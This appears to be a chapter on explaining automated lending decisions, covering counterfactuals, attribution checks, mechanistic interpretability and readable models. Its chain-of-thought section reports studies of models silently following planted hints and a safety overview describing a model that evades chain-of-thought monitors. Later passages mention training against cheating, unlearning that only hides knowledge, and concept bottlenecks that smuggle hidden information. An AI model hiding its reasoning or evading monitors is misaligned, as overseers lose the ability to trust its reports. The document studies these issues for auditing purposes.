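A *counterfactual* explanation names the smallest change to the application that would have led to a different decision. It is the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested might satisfy CK's right to information. The bank's loan formula with four weights shows how it works. With two missed payments, debts worth 40% of her income and six years in her job, the applicant scored 0.55, and she needed less than 0.20. She would have got the loan with any one of these changes:

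- no missed payments
- one missed payment and debts of 13% of her income
- no debts and ten years in her job
- 22 years in her job

All four are true. Which is smallest depends on how one weighs a missed payment against a year of work, and the formula doesn't specify that. The first two are useless as advice because she can't undo a missed payment, and the last would take her 16 years. She could act on the third, but it would take four years, and the bank will probably have replaced the model by then. Paying off her debts now would only lower p to 0.27, which isn't enough.

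A counterfactual is easier to check than an attribution because the bank can confirm it by running the model once. But the bank chooses which counterfactual to send. Suppose a more complicated model would also have approved the applicant if she lived in a different postcode. The bank can truthfully write to her about missed payments and never mention where she lives. She or an auditor would find out only by asking for a run with a different postcode.

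### Checks to run before relying on an explanation

The most direct way to check an explanation is to change the fact it names and see how the score changes. If a SHAP chart attributes a refusal mostly to the applicant's debts, the lender can lower the debts in small steps and rerun the network each time. If the score hardly moves, that suggests the explanation is wrong, but doesn't prove it. Two facts may each be enough for a refusal, and then changing only one has no effect, so the lender should also try changing both together. The altered applications need to be realistic, since a network may respond oddly to someone with large monthly repayments and no debts.

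Running a second explanation method is almost as easy. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of them had seen such methods disagree about the same decision in their daily work. Sometimes both methods are right because they measure different things. In network B above, SHAP gives debts a positive attribution because the applicant's risk is higher than a typical applicant's, while the gradient is negative because her risk would fall if she borrowed slightly more. A lender that knows which comparison it wants can choose between them.

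Two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong, because similar methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That could reduce confusion for users, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful when the supplier has trained the model to produce it.

A third check requires access to the weights. Julius Adebayo and colleagues reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a network's weights contain what it has learned, so an explanation of its decisions ought to change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. In the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient is the two weights, so it changes whenever they do. The tester randomises the whole network, or one layer at a time, and compares the explanations before and after. Another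 version of the test retrains the network on data with shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the tests found that some saliency methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. A doctor using one of these methods would see much the same map whether or not the network had learned anything about disease.

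Later results complicate this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and the data. Its experiments included images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on such tasks, and its maps picked out the right object. So a method that fails on one dataset may be usable on another, and a pass shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. The lender would have to ask its supplier to run the test.

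### Reasons that a language model writes itself

A bank could give the whole application file to a language model, which writes out a chain of thought before it recommends a decision. The chain of thought may leave out whatever determined the recommendation, even though it looks like the most natural kind of explanation.

To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers it did not choose. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

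Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on 12 reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was as low as 35.5% for one of them. These percentages are uncertain, because three automatic ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who receives only the final answer will often not learn about the hint.

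In these tests the hint is part of the question. A bank's model is more likely to come across a hint in a document, such as a note from a branch manager who dislikes the applicant. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in 15 models. Each hint revealed a preference of the user, such as a political leaning. It appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned to the model, and it either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from things like emails.

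Gema and colleagues required the reasoning to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference; a mention was not enough. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Gema and colleagues also measured the share of all answers that followed a cue without admitting it. For example, if half the answers follow a cue and 60% of those admit it, then 20% of all answers are silently tailored. The measured share was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for cues that came through a tool.

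Asking the models to be more open didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues instructed them to attribute information to its source, the gap between the two routes narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became more likely to follow cues in the user's message without saying so. A bank that wants to rely on written reasons should plant a few notes in test files and check whether the reasons mention them.

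*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention a hint only when it checks its answer at the end, without having relied on it, so looking for mentions of the hint can mislead in both directions. This is a fair criticism of using the hint test as a general measure of faithfulness, since a short account of a decision always leaves something out, as Fleisher's idealisations do. It is a weaker defence for a bank whose model followed the branch manager's note without mentioning it, because the note is what the applicant would most want to know about. Another test, which Young credits to Lanham and colleagues, cuts the reasoning short or inserts a mistake to see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the answer probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

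Results for one model may not carry over to its successor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has lower *monitorability* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to detect misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

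The model's architecture may make this worse. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

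### Explanations that nobody has tried on people

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) examined 18,254 papers on explainable AI from a large database. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test on people, such as "user interview". The researchers read those 253 and found that 0.7% of the original 18,254 had tested their explanations on people.

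The true share is probably higher, because Suh and colleagues checked only the 253 papers by hand and so missed any study whose title and abstract didn't use the expected words. An earlier review they cite found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated its methods with users. They point out that even ten times their own figure would be only 7%, though the earlier review suggests the share could be higher than that at leading conferences. On either estimate, most methods reach lenders without evidence that anyone has understood their explanations.

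Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues did find were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Some used students in place of the doctors or pilots the explanation was for, and some just asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable. People can answer yes when an explanation is clear but false. The lender could set a harder test by giving applicants their explanations, asking each to predict whether the network would accept her if her debts were halved, and then running the network with that change to see who was right. The lender would need a separate test to find out whether explanations help loan officers catch the network's mistakes.

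## Reading the inside of a trained network

A lender can check an attribution or a counterfactual by running its network again with different inputs, without looking inside it. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the network's internal activity. They record how active each neuron is while a network handles a case, try to describe what that activity represents, and then change it to see whether the output changes as they expected. They have convincingly traced how networks produced some individual answers. But their measures of success can mislead, and in October 2026 a researcher who helped pioneer the field argued that researchers had misread some of its best-known evidence.

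### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small model that predicts a fact about a case from the activity inside a larger model. Suppose the invented lender suspects that its network works out who is self-employed, although that isn't one of the 50 inputs. The supplier runs 2,000 old applications through the network and records the values of the 100 neurons in the second layer each time. It then fits a formula much like the loan formula with four weights:

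p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(b + w₁h₁ + … + w₁₀₀h₁₀₀)))

Here h₁ to h₁₀₀ are the neurons' values and p is the estimated probability that the applicant is self-employed. Fitting the probe sets b and the 100 values of w but does not change the network's weights.

The supplier has to test the probe on fresh applications, because a formula with 101 adjustable numbers can fit almost any 101 cases perfectly, even if the labels are random. Suppose the probe gets 90% of fresh cases right when half the applicants are self-employed. The lender then knows that the second layer holds enough information to tell the two groups apart, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that often accompanies self-employment, such as irregular income.

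An *intervention* can help settle whether the network uses the information. The supplier shifts the 100 values in the direction of the probe's weights until the probe's answer flips, then lets the network finish its calculation. If the score hardly moves, the network probably makes little use of what the probe detects. The shift may create a combination of values that no real applicant would produce, so researchers often use *patching* instead, copying values from one run into another. For a salaried applicant, the supplier could replace only the part of the network's activity that the probe measures with the same part from a self-employed applicant's run. Even then, a small effect isn't conclusive, because other neurons may carry the same information.

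### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is supposed to produce a list of a network's concepts without being told what they are, even if the network stores them in superposition. It is a second network, and its training data are the first network's activity. Researchers run the first network on a large amount of text and record the values x at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to turn each x into a much longer list f, and to rebuild x from that list:

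f = ReLU(Wx + b)  x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this total as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt copy. The second penalizes activity in the list, with weight λ, so most entries end up as zero. Each entry is a *feature*, and the matching column of D, which has length 1, is the feature's direction. Researchers, or another language model, read the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a name such as "Golden Gate Bridge". *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reports that Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into over 4,000 features, and that Templeton and colleagues later extracted about 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet.

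The penalty λ affects which features the autoencoder learns. In the earlier example of three concepts in two neurons, a seasonal job was (−0.5, 0.87) and a guarantor was (−0.5, −0.87), so an applicant with both has the values (−1, 0). The autoencoder can represent her as one unit of "seasonal job" and one of "guarantor", which incurs a penalty of 2λ. If it has an unused feature, it can instead give that feature the direction (−1, 0), which incurs a penalty of only λ. When many seasonal workers have guarantors, training will favour the combined feature, whether or not the lending network treats the combination differently from its two parts. The features therefore depend on the autoencoder's size, penalty and training data as well as on the network it describes.

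The penalty also makes the copies too weak. For a single concept at strength 1, copied at strength f, the squared error plus the penalty is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the copy has only 90% of the right strength. Errors of various kinds add up in a large model. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced some of GPT-4's activity with copies from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

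### Tracing one answer

An *attribution graph* shows which features influenced one answer, and which features influenced those. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Training might have produced a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or the model might take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

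Lindsey and colleagues first trained a stand-in for the model's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features reproduce what the neurons pass on to later layers. For this one sentence, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer. They kept the model's *attention*, which moves information between words, as it was in the original run, and added entries for what the stand-in failed to reproduce. Finally, they removed the weak links and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

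The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital city, and the two paths together led to "Austin". A weaker link ran directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step path, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step path, since a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer.

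Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight, by their own judgment, from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples in the paper come from these successes. If the same rate held for a bank trying to trace 20 refusals it had made using a language model, it could expect about five useful graphs and wouldn't know beforehand which five. Even a successful graph covers only a small part of what the model computes, and because the method holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

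A graph can still show that a model's explanation of its own working is false. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the same model adds 36 and 59, and found one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that computes its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on a shared workspace of *verbalizable representations*, meaning internal patterns that a model can put into words. If a model's important reasoning passes through such a workspace, an auditor has much less to read. She would still need to find out what the model computes elsewhere, because the computations that worry her may not pass through it.

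### What the methods get wrong

Researchers have trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The resulting features often score about the same on the usual summary measures as features from a trained network. One possible reason is that text already has a structure of overlapping concepts, and a random network preserves much of it. Some features of trained networks clearly come from learning, but a good average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found them. Adebayo and colleagues found the same weakness in some saliency maps by randomising the weights.

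Simpler methods have also beaten autoencoders at practical tasks. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well a method can detect a concept inside a language model or *steer* the model's outputs towards that concept. Autoencoders did worse than simple baselines at both, and the best way to steer was to put the request in the prompt. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found the same year that ordinary probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and made autoencoders a lower priority. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines* disputes the AxBench result on steering.

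In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues list gaps that better engineering alone may not close. Autoencoders describe a network's activity, but don't explain how its weights produce that activity. They also rest on the assumption that each concept is a direction, although some concepts may have a more complicated shape. Researchers have few networks whose workings they already know, so they can rarely check an interpretation against the right answer, and an appealing one based on a handful of examples can remain accepted for years.

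### The cat and car neuron

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became a standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata withdrew that interpretation on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, which a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle have in common. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

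Cammarata and his colleagues could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He argues that superposition, in which a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts to share them, was the wrong explanation. After he improved the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, the smallest versions should mix unrelated concepts the most, but he reports that their neurons instead covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

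He explains most remaining mixtures as meanings that developed from one original meaning. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, researchers can study a network's neurons directly and may not need an autoencoder to separate the concepts first.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It adds that the success of autoencoders doesn't prove the hypothesis, because they can recover readable features even where there is no superposition.

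### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

Discussion of Cammarata's essay has focused mainly on three percentages. The essay gives the first and third, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports the second.

| Share of neurons | Network | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% in 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | An automatic explanation predicted the neuron's activity well enough |
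| About 70% in 2026 | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 | The neuron had one main meaning |
| About 90% in 2026 | Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately | That side of the neuron had one main job, often with small related offshoots |

In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron and use it to predict the neuron's activity. A neuron counted towards the 1.7% if the predictions accounted for roughly half of the variation in its activity. An explanation can capture a neuron's main meaning and still fail this test, because much of the variation may come from weak activity on other subjects. The share of GPT-2 XL's neurons counted as explained rose about 40-fold in three years because the tools improved and the standard changed, and nobody has published how much of the rise came from each. The sample size matters much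 less, since chance would usually move a share of 70% among 500 neurons by no more than four percentage points.

The figure for Qwen3-32B is for a newer model and a different unit. Cammarata counts *neuron poles*, assessing each neuron's positive and negative values separately. A neuron that signals guarantors when positive and seasonal jobs when negative would count as two successes, although it has two meanings. If 90% of poles have a single meaning and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have a single meaning in only 81% of neurons. Cammarata says that about 7% of poles have two related meanings and that he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He calls the audit preliminary and warns that the shares depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single thing. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the work is good, also objects to treating the rise from 1.7% to 90%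 as a like-for-like comparison.

### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. Loose definitions are a serious problem for any count made by inspection, because a vague enough description, such as "things with a point", can fit almost any pair of objects.

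Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries about completeness. Knowing what a neuron usually does isn't enough to know what it does in combination with others. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a dangerous behaviour might depend on a group much larger than a pair.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, because Hilton is talking about the whole computation. A label for each neuron is only a small part of that, just as a list of every employee's job title wouldn't explain how a bank came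 to make a bad loan.

Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring the company or partnering with it.

### The companion paper and the first replies

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the 90% claim. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each *token* (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those groups to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also report that most neurons have either a single function or one that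 matters far more than the rest, though they accept that some have several unrelated meanings.

Their tests of the descriptions answer part of Nanda's objection, because a vague description should lead to poor predictions. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than it sounds. If a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages and the model classifies 95% of both kinds correctly, it will correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 495 others. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the replacement could have undone.

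In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test of weak activity on 23 open models, with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading descriptions of 286,000 neurons at one a second would take more than three days for a single token. The post also finds that Tigges and colleagues left out a group of neurons that is always switched on. With that group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with the 7.8% they report. inneratom-ai has promised a test of the 90% claim but had not published one by 28 November.

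Evidence from outside Goodfire gives Cammarata some support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", a name that the automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show how often one neuron adds different concepts on different occasions.

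The results so far suggest that neurons in language models are more readable than researchers believed in 2023. They don't yet show that 90% of neurons have one meaning, and they don't measure how often anyone can explain a whole answer, the kind of explanation a refused applicant needs.

### What an organisation can use today

Probes are the most practical of these tools, because they take little compute to run and an organisation can measure how often they are right. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses them as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Goodfire has also used a probe's readings as part of the training signal, to discourage models from cheating, but only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. An organisation that buys a model trained this way should check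 its behaviour separately, because a lower reading may mean that the model cheats less, or that its activity has changed so that the probe no longer detects the cheating.

Someone without labelled examples can start from the neurons themselves. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add to the output generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a bank that has such examples should train a classifier on them. Comparing an adapted model with the original, neuron by neuron, also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had trained into the adapted model. A bank whose supplier adapts an open model could commission the same check if it obtained both sets of weights. Shone and Dunlap also found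 that most methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it, so a bank has reason to test a supplier's claim that its model has forgotten something.

Each method needs a different kind of access:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Probe | Recorded activity from one layer, for cases with known labels |
| Sparse autoencoder | Recorded activity from a very large amount of text, or an autoencoder that someone has already trained for the same model |
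| Attribution graph | The weights, a trained stand-in for the neurons, and an analyst's time for each answer |
| Intervention | Control of the model while it runs, so that someone can change the activity partway through |

A customer with enough skill and computing power can do all of this with an open-weight model, but none of it with a model that they can only send text to and read replies from. Third-party tools may not last. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* offered a public interface for exploring Llama 3, but the company had retired the interface by February 2026. It now sells a research platform called Silico for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

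The invented lender can get a probe without seeing its supplier's weights. It can send the supplier labelled applications, receive the neuron values for each one, and then fit and test the probe itself. To use the probe on a new application, it needs the neuron values for that application too. Retraining from different random starting weights can give every neuron a new role, as Burrell's digit recogniser showed, so the contract should entitle the lender to a new set of neuron values for its labelled applications whenever the supplier replaces the network.

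## Choosing between a readable model and an opaque one

Probes, attributions and reruns each recover part of what a network computes. A readable model gives a lender the whole decision rule from the start, so the lender should check whether it needs a network before using those tools to explain one. A network is often unnecessary for tables of data, such as loan applications, but is usually needed for images and text, although designers can make parts of it easier to read.

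### Points scores, rule lists and additive models

A *points score* adds up small whole numbers. One that Rudin reproduces estimates the chance that police will arrest a released prisoner within three years. Prior arrests add points, being 18 to 24 at release adds one, and being 40 or older takes one away. A score of s corresponds to a probability of

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s − 1)))

A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which corresponds to a 12% risk, while a 20-year-old with none scores 1, which corresponds to a 50% risk. A program called RiskSLIM chose the points by searching the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for a combination that fits past cases well and uses few facts. Rounding the weights of an ordinary formula is quicker but tends to give a less accurate score.

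In a *rule list*, the first rule that applies decides the case. A lender's list might be: refuse anyone with two or more missed payments; otherwise refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, unless they have a guarantor; otherwise approve. CORELS, the program that found three rules to rival COMPAS, looks for the list with the smallest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

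If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

An *additive model* has one curve for each fact:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The loan formula with four weights is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines, and z becomes a probability in the same way. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues built an additive model that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. It starts from z = −2.2, a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, so a patient with both has a risk of about 30% if nothing else changes it. Their best version, GA2M, also includes a few pairs of facts, such as age and cancer, and displays each pair as a heat map.

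A readable form doesn't help much if the model is too long, as with Burrell's spam filter. Caruana and colleagues built an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Nobody will study all of them, but a doctor can sort the terms by how much each raised one patient's risk and read the top six.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict deaths from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for *logistic regression*, which has the same form as the loan formula. The AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

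Another program in the project learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that doctors told the researchers this was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Suppose 20% of them would die at home but only 5% in intensive care. The death rate in the records would be 5%, and a hospital that relied on this figure to decide whom to admit would send patients with asthma home, where their risk is 20%.

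Testing the models on more records could not have exposed the problem, because the patients with asthma in the test data had also received intensive care. A model that predicted low risk for them therefore scored better.

The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, though Caruana and colleagues don't report that anyone confirmed it. The researchers knew how to repair this, for example by retraining without the patients who had asthma. They were more worried about patterns nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network might have learned to send them home too. The project chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

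Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to 14,199 patients from the same project. It showed the asthma pattern again, and also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, which the original researchers had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate also led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because hospitals had recorded normal ones as zero.

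The researchers could have found all this in a network too, but only by testing for it. They could have switched asthma on and off in each patient's record and rerun the network, as the lender can with an applicant's debts. But someone would have had to think of testing each of the 46 facts recorded about a patient, and there are also 1,035 pairs of facts. The additive model shows every curve whether or not anyone suspects a problem. It is also easier to repair, because a doctor can flatten the asthma curve without changing the others. A network retrained without the asthma entry might learn the same pattern from wheezing, which is also in the data. The doctor's repair still depends on a judgment about what would happen without intensive care, which these records can't confirm.

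### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of their additive models with that of two opaque methods that combine many decision trees:

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single facts only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs (GA2M) | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
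| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best readable model scored highest on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The table doesn't include neural networks, but the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with GA2M.

Rudin also describes a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead entered a readable additive model and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on the same data. Her team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and training again. A comparison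 on one fixed dataset leaves out that gain. Rudin and Caruana both develop readable models, so a buyer should repeat the comparison on its own data.

Rudin also argues that such results should be common. She calls all the models that come close to the best accuracy on a dataset the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr developed this argument mathematically. They found that the set tends to be large when very different methods perform about equally well on a dataset, which gives the lender an easy way to judge whether a simple model is worth looking for. In later work, Semenova and colleagues argued that noisy outcomes make the set larger. Loan outcomes are noisy because repayment depends on illnesses and redundancies that don't appear on application forms. A good readable model is therefore likely but not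 guaranteed, and finding one can take a lot of computing.

TabPFN, a neural network for tables that Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, was trained on millions of artificial tables. A lender gives it past loans and new applications together, and it predicts the new outcomes within seconds, without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate on average than well-tuned tree methods. However, the headline scores were scaled so that the worst method on each dataset got 0 and the best got 1, which makes small differences look large, and TabPFN was compared mainly with other opaque models. The result weakens any claim that complex models never help with tables, but the lender can't tell from it how many wrong decisions TabPFN would prevent compared with a good additive model.

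### What design can add for images and language

An additive model is of little use for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin describes image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network measures how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers match stored examples, then adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A person can see which parts matched, but not how the network calculated their similarity.

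In a model with a *concept bottleneck*, the first part predicts named concepts from the input, and the second predicts the result from those concepts alone, often with a simple weighted sum. A vet could correct a wrongly predicted concept, such as the position of a sheep's ears, and see how the result changes. But the concepts may leave out useful information, as the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

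*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) measured how much performance is lost by making a model readable, using models that judge pain from sheep's faces. It scored them by *kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A model that had to decide from eight concept values scored 0.524, and one that offered no explanation scored 0.609. The results varied between rounds of testing by nearly as much as that gap, so its size is uncertain. The concepts themselves were 80% accurate, while always naming the most common state would have been 87% accurate. The model did worse on common states because it also had to detect the rare ones that indicate pain. A buyer should therefore ask how often the model recognises each concept when it is present.

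Some models also learn to pass other information through the bottleneck's concepts. If the concept "ears back" can take any value between 0 and 1, a model can learn to use the difference between 0.71 and 0.72 to encode information unrelated to ears. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that such models can be accurate while their explanations are unfaithful. It proposes using a separate, fixed model to describe the image in words, so that the classifier can't influence the description.

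Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put a bottleneck near the end of a language model with eight billion parameters. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model has more than 33,000 named concepts, and a user can strengthen or suppress one without retraining. On standard tests it scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In the developers' experiments, the performance loss from the bottleneck did not grow with model size. These are the company's own figures. The sum is exact only for the last step, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers determined which concepts were present. The unnamed concepts also far outnumber the named ones.

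### Transformers with mostly zero weights

OpenAI has tried to make the whole network simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small *transformers*, the kind of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to trace.

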